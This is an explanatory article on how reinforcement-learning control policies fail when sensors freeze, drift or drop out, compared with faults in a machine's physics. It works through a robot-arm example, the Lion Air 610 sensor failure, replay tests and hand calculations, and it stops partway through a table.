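# Frozen and Noisy Sensors in Reinforcement Learning: Faults in What a Policy Observes Versus Faults in the Physics

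## How a learned policy uses sensors, and the ways a sensor can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns the numbers it receives at each moment into an action. Engineers train such policies, usually in a simulator, to control robot arms, walking machines and thruster-driven platforms. Some of the numbers come from sensors, which can freeze on an old value, drop out, or return readings full of random error.

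A broken sensor is an observation fault. The machine's physics stays the same, but the policy computes its actions from wrong readings. A worn gear or a broken limb is a dynamics fault, because it changes how the machine moves in response to a command. Either fault can make a previously working policy fail, and an arm that misses its target looks much the same in both cases.

### The control loop

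The running example is a simulated robot arm, the Fetch Mobile Manipulator, which has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. Its task is to move the gripper to a random target point and keep it there. The figures that follow come from *Reach*, the Farama Foundation's documentation of the task.

The arm's state is its true condition at a given instant: the angle and speed of every joint, and the gripper's position relative to the target. Software reports part of this state to the policy as a list of numbers called the observation vector. Ten of these numbers give the gripper's position and velocity along three axes and the displacement and speed of each finger. Three more give the target's position, and another three repeat the gripper's position so that software can compare it with the target.

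The policy turns these numbers into an action, which here is four values between −1 and 1. Three specify a small movement along each axis, and the fourth, for the fingers, has no effect in this task. The simulator applies the action for 0.04 seconds, the arm moves, and the policy receives a new observation vector and a reward. In the version of the task with graded rewards, the reward is minus the distance in metres between gripper and target, so it is −0.1 when the gripper is 10 centimetres away. An episode lasts 50 steps, or two seconds.

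### State, observation and memory

Researchers write this loop as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the transition dynamics p(s′|s, a), which give the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the present state and action hold everything relevant to the next state, so that earlier history adds nothing. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts it to raise the expected return:

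G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂, … are the rewards of successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024) searched for good training settings on the Fetch arm and arrived at a γ of about 0.83 for one of their two algorithms. At that value, a reward ten steps later counts for about 16 percent of an immediate one.

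In a Markov decision process (MDP), the policy observes the full state, but on a real machine it rarely does. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) therefore adds an observation function O(o|s), the probability that the policy receives observation vector o when the true state is s. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) argue in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* that almost every real system is partially observable. For example, the observation vector has no entry for motor wear or sensor health.

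An observation fault replaces only the observation function O, and a dynamics fault replaces only the transition dynamics p. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) list the observation mechanism and the transition dynamics separately among five parts of the loop that can change. None of the studies they mapped had tested a change in the observation mechanism.

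With the observation function O(o|s), an observation depends only on the present state, but a sensor stuck on its last good value gives a reading from an earlier one. Including the stuck value in the state solves this without changing the arm's physics.

In principle a controller can cope with partial observation by keeping a belief, a probability for every state the machine might be in. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which each new observation updates the belief. The update has two steps. The controller first uses the transition dynamics to work out where the last action has probably taken the machine, then reweights each candidate state by how well it fits the new reading:

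b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′) × Σₛ p(s′|s, a) b(s)

A reading that is implausible given the previous ones can lose most of its influence this way, but only if O allows for faulty readings. If O models the sensor as exact, the belief follows the readings even when they are wrong.

Many learned policies are feedforward networks with no memory or belief state. They compute the action from the current observation vector only, so the same vector always produces the same probabilities over actions. If the vector describes a raised arm while the real arm is low, the policy outputs an action suited to a raised arm. It stores no earlier readings, so it cannot detect a sudden jump or a value that has stayed the same while the arm moved.

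Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe two common ways to add history to a policy's input. One is to stack several recent observations into a single input, as the Atari-playing program DQN did with four video frames. The other is to use a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step. There is some evidence that adding history helps when sensors fail. The literature review in *MEMBOT* (2025), a paper on robot control with intermittent sensing, cites work in which recurrent policies outperformed both feedforward policies and classical filters when readings flickered or went blank. The review found few studies that focused mainly on sensor dropout.

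### What a faulty sensor reports

Let x(t) be the true value of some quantity at step t, such as the angle of the arm's shoulder-lift joint in radians, and let y(t) be the sensor's reading. A healthy sensor gives y(t) = x(t) plus a little noise. The fault begins at step τ, its onset. Suppose the true angle rises by 0.02 at every step and is 0.40 at onset. The last good reading, one step before onset, was 0.38, and the true angle ten steps after onset is 0.60.

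| Fault | Reported value y(t) from onset | Reading ten steps after onset (truth: 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the last good value | x(τ − 1) | 0.38 |
| Frozen at a wrong constant | c | −1.50, if c = −1.5 |
| Dropped to a default | a preset value, often 0 | 0 |
| Biased | x(t) + b | 0.65, if b = 0.05 |
| Drifting | x(t) + k(t − τ) | 0.65, if k = 0.005 |
| Noisy | x(t) + ε(t), with a new random ε at each step | 0.60 plus or minus a random error |

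The constant of −1.5 radians comes from an experiment on relearning in which Schoepp and colleagues froze the shoulder-lift sensor of the Fetch arm at that value. A sensor that freezes at a wrong constant usually jumps when the fault begins. A sensor that holds its last good value starts with almost no error, and the error grows only as the arm moves away from where it was. Bias and drift give the same number at the step in the table, and they can be distinguished only by the readings before and after it. Drift need not be linear. The formulas in *Tureis* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant smart-home sensors, allow any error that keeps growing with time.

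Faults can also be temporary. In *Tureis*, each fault has an onset and a duration, after which the reading is correct again. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues simulate stuck and dropped sensors with two settings, the probability that a sensor fails and the number of steps for which it stays failed. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions, has a dropout fault that sets each entry to zero at random after onset, with a probability that rises to 0.8 at the highest severity and no set outage length. Both kinds of fault are called dropout, but fifty scattered zeros and a single fifty-step blackout are quite different problems for a policy.

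Zero is an awkward default for a missing reading because it is often a valid reading. A shoulder angle of 0 is a real posture, so a policy that receives 0 from a silent sensor will act as if the arm were in that posture. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends including each measurement's age and a flag for whether it is valid in the observation vector. These entries let a policy distinguish a default from a true zero, or an old reading from a fresh one. They help much less with a miscalibrated angle sensor, because its false readings arrive on schedule and appear valid.

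### Faults in the physics

The matching dynamics faults begin with the actuators, the motors, valves and thrusters that carry out commands. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) covers several of them with one formula, for a floating robot with eight thrusters:

applied thrust = s × commanded thrust + δ

A healthy thruster has s = 1 and δ = 0. A partly blocked thruster has an s between 0 and 1, and a dead one has s = 0. A thruster whose valve has jammed open has s = 1 but a positive δ, so it pushes constantly whatever the policy commands. An actuator can also stick. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a stuck actuator keeps repeating an earlier action while the policy issues new commands, and the benchmark logs the commanded and executed actions separately.

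Schoepp and colleagues gave the Fetch arm a slipping elbow that moves x + 0.05 radians when commanded to move x. The biased sensor in the table adds 0.05 to the reading instead of the motion.

Other dynamics faults alter the body. On a simulated four-legged robot, the same researchers cut the range of one hip joint from 30 degrees in either direction to 5, and in another test they halved the lower part of one leg. In a third test, they left the broken-off half hanging from a loose joint and excluded its data from the observation vector to keep the vector the same length. The policy had to drag a piece of leg it had no readings from, so a fault in the physics can also deprive a policy of information. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues change the length and mass of a pole balanced on a cart, the damping in joints, and the friction between foot and ground.

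### One bad sensor, several wrong entries

The observation vector of the Fetch arm includes the gripper's position but not the shoulder angle. A real arm must calculate that position from its joint angles and link lengths (forward kinematics), so one bad joint sensor causes errors in entries that seem unrelated to it. The standard simulator instead reads the position directly from the physics engine.

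A simplified arm shows the size of the effect. Take two links of 0.4 metres each that move in a vertical plane, with shoulder angle θ₁ and elbow angle θ₂. The gripper's position relative to the shoulder is:

- forward reach = 0.4 cos θ₁ + 0.4 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)
- height = 0.4 sin θ₁ + 0.4 sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Suppose the elbow angle is 0.5 and the true shoulder angle is 0.60. The gripper is then 0.51 metres forward and 0.58 metres up. If the shoulder sensor has frozen at 0.38, as in the first row of the table, the same formulas give 0.63 metres forward and 0.46 metres up, which is 17 centimetres from the real position. In the Fetch task, the gripper has reached the target when it is within 5 centimetres of it.

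In the full observation vector, the entries that repeat the gripper's position for comparison with the target are also wrong, as are the velocity entries if software calculates them from the same angle. The finger readings stay correct. The environment calculates the reward from the repeated position, so the fault may affect the reward too. If it does, the arm earns a high score when the calculated gripper position is at the target, even though the real gripper may be well away from it.

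### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the sea off Java about eleven minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's official transport accident investigator, the sequence began with a single failure, a high bias in one sensor.

The sensor was a small vane on the left side of the nose that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which oncoming air meets the aircraft. It read 21 degrees higher than the matching sensor on the right, most likely because a repair workshop had miscalibrated it the year before. Onboard computers use the angle of attack to correct other measurements, so the captain's airspeed and altitude displays were also wrong. A stall warning shook the control column for nearly the whole flight.

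The reading also went to an automatic control law, MCAS. When the angle of attack was too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It took the angle from only one vane. Each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots had trimmed the nose back up. The captain countered it repeatedly. After the first officer took over, the corrections were too small, and the force needed to pull back the control column exceeded 100 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75.

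Engineers wrote MCAS, so it was not a learned policy, but like one it turned an observation into an action. Its command would have suited an aircraft close to a stall, but this aircraft was not close to one, and its wings and tail responded normally to the controls. KNKT lists nine contributing factors, and several concern people and procedures, including Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, the absence of MCAS from the flight manuals, and a missing alert that should have appeared when the two vanes disagreed. The crew of the previous flight had met the same fault in the same aircraft, but they switched off the electric trim, adjusted the stabilizer by hand and landed safely. Boeing has since revised the software to compare the two vanes and keep MCAS inactive when they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

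## Deciding whether a fault lies in the observation or in the dynamics

After the Lion Air 610 crash, investigators could tell that one of the aircraft's vanes was faulty because there was a second vane to compare it with. When a robot arm starts to miss, there is often less evidence to show whether the fault is in a sensor or in the arm itself, yet the repair depends on which it is. Filtering the readings may help if an encoder (a joint-angle sensor) is noisy, but it does nothing for a worn gear.

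### The factor that changed

Wibowo and colleagues write the joint probability of everything in one step of the control loop as a product of five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s, o) p(s′|s, a) p(r|s, a, s′)

A fault belongs to the factor whose rule changed. The sensors determine p(o|s), the policy as the machine runs it determines p(a|s, o), the physics determines p(s′|s, a), and the scoring rule determines p(r|s, a, s′). The factor p(s) matters only at the start of an episode, since every later state results from the previous step.

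The product assumes that, once the state and action are fixed, the reading affects neither the next state nor the reward. Several of the hard cases below come from machines or simulators that break one of these two assumptions.

New data do not prove that a rule has changed. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, obstacles in a grid move one cell per step under a fixed rule. Every observation differs from the last, but nothing has shifted until someone replaces the rule. Similarly, a robot arm that trained with a noisy encoder has no fault in this sense if it works with the same noise. When a sensor freezes, the arm may enter postures it never visited in training, but the changed sensor causes these new states, so they are not evidence of changed physics.

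Even when the observations look familiar, the sensor or the dynamics may have changed. Suppose a robot starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera has become mirrored. The robot observes "left" with probability 0.7 in both periods because the two changes cancel out. The mirroring may become apparent only when the robot moves and the image moves the wrong way. Applying the criterion directly therefore requires access to the true state. The section on detection covers how far readings alone can separate the two kinds of fault.

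The answer also depends on what counts as the state. In a benchmark of robots that work from camera images, Wibowo and colleagues assign a recoloured background to the initial state, a light that moves during the episode to the dynamics, and a shifted camera to the observation. All three can change the image without changing how the arm moves. A workable convention for sensor faults is to treat anything beyond the sensor's casing, such as fog in the room, as part of the state, and anything on or inside the casing, such as fog on the lens, as part of the sensor.

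### Replaying the same actions

A simulator gives access to the true state, which turns the criterion into an experiment:

1. Save the simulator's complete state, including the memory of any controller and the random number generator.
2. Run the policy without the fault and record every action it outputs.
3. Restore the saved state, switch the fault on, and feed in the recorded actions in the same order. The policy takes no part in this run.
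4. Compare the true states of the two runs, step by step.

When the same recorded actions are replayed with and without the fault, the true states agree at every step if only p(o|s) changed, however wrong the readings are. If p(s′|s, a) changed, the true states separate at the first step where the fault has an effect. Bad readings can't affect the physics in this test because the actions are fixed. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of deliberate attacks on learned policies, that an altered observation affects the future only if it changes the policy's decision.

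The shoulder joint from the earlier table has a true angle of 0.40 at onset, and each of the ten recorded commands raises it by 0.02.

| Condition during the replay | True angle after ten steps | Reading after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sensor frozen at its last good value | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Sensor drifting by 0.005 per step | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Joint slipping an extra 0.005 per step | 0.65 | 0.65 |

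The drifting sensor and the slipping joint give the same reading at every one of the ten steps. Only the true angle separates them.

The policy must not choose the actions in the second run. If it acts on the faulty readings, it chooses different actions, the arm moves differently, and the true states diverge from those in the first run whether the fault is in the observation or in the dynamics.

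A divergence between the two runs is stronger evidence than agreement. On the four-legged robot with the restricted hip joint, the two runs will be identical if the hip never turns past its new limit in the recording. Repeating the replay from many starting states, with some large or random actions among the recordings, makes it more likely to expose such a fault. The comparison should cover physical quantities only, because a model may store a frozen sensor's held value as part of the state, and that entry will differ even though the arm works normally.

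A simulated noise fault can also spoil the test if it draws from the same random number generator as the physics, because it then shifts all later draws and changes the arm's path for no physical reason. Giving the fault its own generator avoids this. Some simulators do not repeat a run exactly, so the difference between two healthy replays shows how much disagreement to ignore. On a real machine, nobody can restore a state exactly, so the comparison needs repeated runs and an independent measurement, such as one from external cameras.

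### An encoder that also drives the joint

Many policies do not command motor torque directly. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, trained a policy for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. About 33 times a second the policy sends each motor a target angle, and an internal controller converts the target to torque. Such a controller typically follows this rule:

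torque = k₁ × (target angle − measured angle) − k₂ × measured speed

The policy also observes the 12 motor angles. If the same encoder supplies both the policy and the controller, a frozen reading affects the physics through the controller as well as through the policy's actions.

Suppose the joint is at 0.38 radians, the target is 0.60, and k₁ is 50 newton-metres per radian. With a working encoder, the torque starts at 11 newton-metres and shrinks as the joint approaches the target. With the encoder frozen at 0.38, the first term stays at 11 wherever the joint goes. If the controller calculates speed from the same encoder, the second term stays at zero and the controller does not brake the joint. The joint drives past 0.60 until a stop or some other force halts it.

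Replaying the policy's target angles now produces different true states, so p(s′|s, a) has changed along with p(o|s). Replaying the recorded torques produces identical states. Both results are correct because the factorisation depends on whether a is a target angle or a torque. Everything after the policy's output is part of its environment, so for the policy the frozen encoder is both an observation fault and a dynamics fault. The two replays show that the motor and leg work correctly and that the fault enters the dynamics through the controller.

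If a simulated test freezes only the entry in the observation vector, the controller still receives the correct angle. The test therefore covers a different fault from the one the real robot would have, and probably a milder one. On Lion Air 610, the fault affected both observation and dynamics: the faulty vane caused false readings on the pilots' displays and also led MCAS to move the stabilizer against their inputs.

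Sensor delay can also be a change in the observation, if the policy receives the late readings, or in the dynamics, if the joint controller receives them and the leg responds differently to a command. Zhang and colleagues list a sensor latency of up to 40 milliseconds, more than one control step, among the ways the real A1 may differ from its simulator, along with mass and motor strength.

### A sensor that feeds the score or ends the episode

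The second assumption, that the reading does not affect the reward, fails when software calculates the reward from a sensor. The fault then changes p(r|s, a, s′) as well as p(o|s). Schott and colleagues leave altered rewards out of their survey because only training uses the reward function, which is reasonable for a policy that has finished training. But researchers usually judge a policy by its return, and a policy that relearns after a fault needs the reward again.

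The frozen shoulder sensor caused a 17-centimetre error in the simplified arm. If an arm held that error for a whole episode of the Fetch task with its calculated position exactly on the target, the reported return would be 0, while the return calculated from the true position would be −8.5. It makes sense to log both, because the true return measures how well the arm did and the reported return is what a learner on the real machine would receive.

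A sensor fault can also end an episode. Suppose a walking robot's episode stops when its height reading leaves a set range. If the height sensor drops to zero, the episode ends immediately with the robot still upright. The end of an episode is a transition into a terminal state, so the fault now affects p(s′|s, a). In the replay test, the two runs agree until one of them stops. If the real robot has an emergency cut-off wired to that sensor, the early stop is a real consequence of the fault and belongs in the test. Otherwise it is an artefact of the simulator's code, and the simulator should check the true height. In a task with a penalty at every step, this artefact can make the fault look less harmful, because a shorter episode accumulates fewer penalties.

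### Noise on the action and noise on the state

Action noise is random error added to the policy's command before the motors carry it out. Wibowo and colleagues count it as a dynamics change, because a stands for the action before the noise, and the same a now leads to different next states. They treat some other changes as policy changes, such as rounding the network's outputs to save computation, which alters p(a|s, o). Their definition of that factor refers to the "executed action", but their treatment of noise shows that a is the policy's command before any motor noise.

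The replay test also needs commands recorded before the noise is added. Replaying commands recorded after that point reproduces the noisy run exactly, so the actuators wrongly appear to be fine.

Noise of the same nominal size can reduce a policy's return by very different amounts depending on whether it affects the observations or the actions. Wibowo and colleagues reclassified published results for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A policy trained without noise earned a return of 5,751. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut that to 901 when they affected the observations and to 3,790 when they affected the actions. This does not mean that sensors matter more than motors in general, since an error of 0.10 may not be equally severe in a sensor reading and a motor command.

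Noise added to the state itself is easier to mistake for observation noise. In *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024) tested policies on CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. After each simulated step, they added random noise to the state and started the next step from the noisy state. They introduce the noise in their tests as "(observation or action) noise", but it changes the pole's actual position, so it is a change in the dynamics, and they treat it as one in their mathematics.

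Sensor noise and noise in the physics are easy to confuse in CartPole because the observation vector is the state (the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole). They differ only in whether the program writes the noisy numbers back into the simulation. If a quantity would otherwise stay constant and the typical error is 0.01 at each step, a noisy reading is still off by about 0.01 after 100 steps. If the noise enters the state, the errors accumulate, and the true value has typically moved by √100 × 0.01 = 0.10. A pole's angle moves further than that, since a small tilt grows by itself.

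For simulated walking tasks, Wang and colleagues added noise to the action rather than the state, because noise on the state could produce a physically invalid one, such as a foot inside the floor. In *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), a disturbed state remains valid, though the original dynamics may be unable to reach it. That holds if the designer keeps the disturbance within the simulator's rules, but raw random noise doesn't guarantee it. A faulty reading avoids this problem because it can describe an impossible posture without affecting the physics.

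### Is a disturbed state a special case of disturbed physics?

Two of these papers appear to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues call state perturbation "a special case of transition perturbation", whereas Schott and colleagues call altering the dynamics "a fundamentally different intervention from altering the observations".

The argument of Zhang and colleagues starts from a model of the physics that predicts the next state as f(s, a; w) + η, where w holds physical parameters such as friction and η is random noise. A perturbed state is then

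f(s, a; w) + η + β

with an offset β of limited size. If β counts as one more physical parameter alongside w, a training method built for uncertain friction or mass can handle it too. This is correct, but β is an offset in where the system goes. It plays the same role as the noise in the CartPole test, and a replay would expose it as a dynamics change. The argument does not concern sensors. The two papers seem to conflict mainly because some work on adversarial observations uses "state perturbation" for a false reading of an unchanged state.

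A false reading can affect the system's state only through the policy's decisions, whereas a dynamics fault can affect it directly. This is a more reliable way to separate the two than persistence, which Schott and colleagues give as the reason for their distinction. They argue that the immediate effect of a perturbed observation is confined to one perception and one decision, while a perturbed transition can reshape everything that follows. But a small push to a heavily damped joint dies away, and one false reading can make a walking robot fall and stay down. A policy with memory also carries a false reading forward, and a frozen sensor is wrong at every step.

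One attack in their survey is close to the boundary between observation faults and dynamics faults. The attacker changes the state after the policy has chosen its action but before the physics applies it. For example, the neighbouring cars shift position after a car decides to change lanes but before it moves. The car acts on an outdated observation, much as if its sensors had frozen for a step. However, the neighbouring cars did move, so replaying the same actions without the attack ends in a different true state, and the attack is a dynamics fault.

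### What a bias preserves and a freeze destroys

There is still a sense in which some observation faults look like changed physics to the policy. Suppose the observation vector originally equals the state, and a fault replaces each state s with f(s), where f is invertible: every false reading corresponds to exactly one true state. A constant bias is an example, with f(s) = s + b. If the current reading is o, the true state is f⁻¹(o), and the next reading will be o′ exactly when the next state is f⁻¹(o′). For a finite set of states, the readings then follow a transition rule of their own:

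P′(o′|o, a) = P(f⁻¹(o′)|f⁻¹(o), a)

The right-hand side is the original dynamics with the states renamed. Renaming the states in the reward function too gives a complete Markov decision process with the same optimal return as before. The policy π′(a|o) = π(a|f⁻¹(o)), which undoes the fault and then acts as π would, gets exactly the return that π got without the fault. For the shoulder sensor with a bias of 0.05, undoing the fault means subtracting 0.05.

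The subtraction requires knowing the bias. An unknown bias becomes a hidden part of the state and cannot be determined from a single reading. The argument also fails when a sensor reaches the end of its range, because many true values then produce the same reading.

Even if an equally good policy exists after a fault, the agent may not find it. In a grid-navigation experiment by Wibowo and colleagues, the agent sees a small square of cells around itself. After 250 training episodes, they shifted this view by one cell along both axes, wrapping cells that left one edge around to the opposite edge so that no information was lost. The success rate of DQN, a standard learning algorithm, fell from 96 percent to an average of 44 percent over the next 150 episodes. It ended at 61 percent, although shifting the view back would have restored its old performance at once.

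Some dynamics faults are also relabellings, but of the action instead of the state. The slipping elbow behaves normally if the policy subtracts the 0.05 radians of slip from each command, except at the lower end of the command range, where the corrected command would fall below the minimum.

A sensor frozen at 0.38 gives that reading at every shoulder angle, so a memoryless policy cannot recover the true angle from it. A policy with memory may lose less. If its memory holds an angle of 0.40 from when the fault began and ten commands of 0.02 since then, it can infer an angle of 0.60, provided the joint moved as commanded. That estimate worsens as unpredicted movements accumulate. A dropped sensor erases the same information. Noise erases only part of it, and a policy can cut the typical error by a factor of √n by averaging n independent readings of a stationary joint.

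### The best return a faulty sensor allows

An observation fault can never raise the best achievable return, meaning the highest expected return that any policy could earn, including one trained from scratch for the fault. Write J* for this figure on the healthy machine and J*ₓ for the same machine with the faulty sensor. Then

J*ₓ ≤ J*

This holds because the best policy for the faulty machine can also run on the healthy one, behind a small program that corrupts each reading as the fault would, by holding the last good value, adding the offset or drawing random noise. The policy then receives the same inputs with the same probabilities as on the faulty machine, so it acts the same way, and since the physics is the same it earns J*ₓ. The healthy machine's best policy must therefore earn at least J*ₓ.

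The proof assumes that the physics and the reward do not depend on the sensor reading. This excludes an encoder whose reading is used to control its own joint and a sensor whose reading is used to compute the reward. The proof also assumes that the failure itself gives the policy no new information. If a sensor fails only when a motor overheats, and nothing else measures the temperature, the policy can infer from the failure that the motor is hot, which it could not have learned from the healthy readings.

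The bound holds for policies with enough memory to imitate the fault, and for memoryless policies if the healthy observation vector contains the full state. Otherwise, a sensor fault can improve performance. Suppose a sign at the entrance to a corridor shows whether to turn left or right at the far end. A memoryless policy can't use the sign at the junction because it no longer observes it. If the sensor that reads the sign freezes at the entrance, the observation vector still contains the correct direction at the junction, so the fault helps.

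A dynamics fault, by contrast, can raise the best possible return above its fault-free value. Suppose a gripper starts 30 centimetres from its target, can move at most 3 centimetres per step, and receives a penalty equal to its remaining distance in metres after each step. The best possible return is −1.35. If a gearing fault makes every command move the gripper 50% farther, it can move 4.5 centimetres per step, and the best return rises to about −0.86. Zhang and colleagues' robustness tests include a milder case. They trained policies to balance a pole of length 1.0 and tested them on lengths from 0.3 to 3.0. A pole three times as long takes about 1.7 times as long to tip over, which gives the controller more time to react.

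The bound also holds for some dynamics faults, for the same reason it holds for sensor faults. A healthy machine can reproduce the effect of a weak motor by sending smaller commands, and that of a dead thruster by never firing it. A dynamics fault can make a task easier only when it produces movements that a healthy machine could not.

The gap between J* and J*ₓ depends on where in the task the fault occurs. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an agent can lose nearly all of its observations and still recover, but if its observations are fully corrupted on the bridge, crossing becomes virtually impossible, even with unlimited training. If another path exists, the best policy takes it and loses little reward, but if the bridge is the only way, failure to cross is weak evidence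 about the policy's quality.

The bound also helps check experiments. In the shifted-picture test, PPO, another common learning algorithm, averaged a success rate of 73 percent just before the shift and ended at 90 percent after it. PPO was still learning when the shift came, and a run without the shift also kept improving, so the rise doesn't show that the fault helped. A faulty run should be compared with a healthy run of the same training length. If the policy with the faulty sensor still scores higher by more than the variation between runs, then probably the healthy policy was undertrained, the score was computed from the faulty reading, or the fault also changed the physics.

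## Calculating what a faulty reading does to a fixed policy

The best return on a machine with a faulty sensor comes from a policy that has adapted to the fault. A policy that keeps running as trained usually gets a lower return. We can calculate the difference by hand for a system whose state and action are each a single number.

### A loop with one number

Let x be an error that the policy has to remove, such as the tilt of a rod balanced upright. Left alone, the error grows by 10 percent per step. The policy receives a reading o of the error and pushes back with an action u:

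x′ = 1.1x + u, with u = −0.6o

With a healthy sensor, o equals x, so x′ = 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x. The error halves at every step, so a starting error of 0.1 falls below 0.0001 in ten steps. This policy is optimal when the reward at each step is −(x² + 1.85u²) without discounting, so the losses below come from the faults, not from poor training.

If the sensor freezes at 0 when x is 0.1, the policy outputs u = 0 at every step, and the state grows uncorrected to 0.1 × 1.1⁵⁰, or about 11.7, after 50 steps.

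If the sensor freezes at some other constant c, the policy pushes with −0.6c at every step. The push and the growth cancel only where 0.1x = 0.6c, at x = 6c. Subtracting 6c from both sides of the update gives

x′ − 6c = 1.1(x − 6c)

so the distance from 6c grows by 10 percent per step, and the state runs away from that point in whichever direction it started. If the last good reading was 0.1, the state after 50 steps is 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.1⁵⁰, or about −58.1. That is five times as far off as with the sensor frozen at 0, because the policy keeps pushing against an error that it had removed within two steps.

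The state runs away because the physics is unstable without control, so the same sensor fault can do much less damage on a more stable machine. If the error neither grew nor shrank by itself (a factor of 1.0 instead of 1.1), the same frozen reading of 0.1 would move the state by −0.06 per step, to −2.9 after 50 steps. If the error shrank by 10 percent per step without control, the state would settle at −0.6.

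With a constant bias b, the reading is x + b and the update becomes x′ = 0.5x − 0.6b. The state settles at x = −1.2b. The reading there is −0.2b, which looks almost right even though the true error is larger than the bias. If the bias drifts upward at a steady rate, the state tracks −1.2 times the bias from two steps earlier.

Noise enters the update as −0.6ε, where ε is a new random error with standard deviation σ at each step. The variance v of the state then satisfies v = 0.25v + 0.36σ², which gives v = 0.48σ² and a standard deviation of about 0.69σ. The loop filters out part of the noise, since each error has half as much effect one step later.

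A bias and noise of the same size reduce this policy's reward by exactly the same amount. Under the reward above, an action that misses the best one by v eventually loses 4.07v² of reward, and both faults shift the action by 0.6 times the reading error. The average loss per step is therefore 1.47b² for the bias and 1.47σ² for the noise. The bias causes this loss by holding the state in the wrong place, while the noise causes most of it through needless motor effort. The return alone would not show which fault was present.

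### Outage length and motor limits

In the same example, one long blackout lets the error grow much larger than scattered dropouts do. A dropped reading, recorded as 0, multiplies the state by 1.1, and a good reading multiplies it by 0.5. Fifty of each leave the same final state in any order, but the peak error depends on the order. If good and dropped readings alternate, an error of 0.1 never exceeds 0.11. If the fifty dropped readings come first, the error reaches 11.7 before it starts to shrink.

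On a real machine it might not shrink at all. Suppose the motor can push by at most 1 per step. At x = 10, the state grows by 1 per step, so cancelling that growth takes the motor's full push, and no policy can bring back a state beyond 10. If a blackout starts at x = 0.1, the state passes 10 after 49 steps.

At its highest severity, the dropout fault in OOD-RL-Bench sets each reading to 0 independently with probability 0.8. Even then, the average size of the error shrinks by 2 percent per step, because 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.98. A long run of drops can occasionally push the state far off.

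For this loop, a tester can state the tolerance for a bias as a maximum size and the tolerance for a freeze as a maximum duration. If the state must stay within 0.05 of its target, the largest acceptable bias is about 0.042. If the state must stay below 1 and the sensor freezes at 0 when x is 0.1, something has to intervene within 24 steps.

### The same loop with faulty physics

A change in the physics alters the update even when the sensor is healthy. If the error grows by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.1, the update is x′ = 1.3x − 0.6x = 0.7x. If the motor delivers half of each command, it is x′ = 1.1x − 0.3x = 0.8x. In both cases the error still vanishes, but more slowly. If the motor adds a constant offset d to every command, the update is x′ = 0.5x + d, and the state settles at 2d.

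The table gives the state after 50 steps from a starting error of 0.1. The bias, the standard deviation of the noise and the motor offset are all 0.1.

| Fault | Update | State after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | x′ = 0.5x | 0.00 |
| Sensor frozen at 0 | x′ = 1.1x | 11.7 |
| Sensor frozen at the last good value, 0.1 | x′ = 1.1x − 0.06 | −58.1 |
| Sensor bias | x′ = 0.5x − 0.06 | −0.12 |
| Sensor noise | x′ = 0.5x − 0.6ε | 0 plus or minus about 0.07 |
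| Faster growth (1.3) | x′ = 0.7x | 0.00 |
| Motor at half strength | x′ = 0.8x | 0.00 |
| Motor offset | x′ = 0.5x + 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Dead motor | x′ = 1.1x | 11.7 |

The policy copes with faster growth and a weak motor because a healthy sensor's reading includes the effect of the fault. With faster growth, an error of 0.1 becomes 0.07 after one step instead of 0.05. The sensor reads 0.07, so the next push is 0.042 instead of 0.03. The policy has no information about growth rates, but it doesn't need any because it responds to whatever error remains. When the reading is false, the policy corrects an error that doesn't exist, and the correction itself causes the harm. With a bias of 0.1 and a true error of 0, the first push moves the state to −0.06.

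Even with an accurate sensor, the loop stops recovering once the growth factor exceeds 1.6 or the motor delivers less than a sixth of each command. The example shows that a fixed policy can tolerate a moderate change in the physics without adapting, but has no such protection against faults in its own sensor. It does not show that sensor faults are worse in general, because a dead motor is as bad as a sensor frozen at 0.

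### Stronger and weaker reactions

A designer might try to protect the loop by changing the gain, or reaction strength, from 0.6. The columns show how four of the faults affect the loop at each gain.

| Gain | Error factor per step if growth is 1.3 | Motor offset d: state settles at | Sensor bias b: state settles at | Sensor noise σ: state varies by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 5d | −1.5b | 0.50σ |
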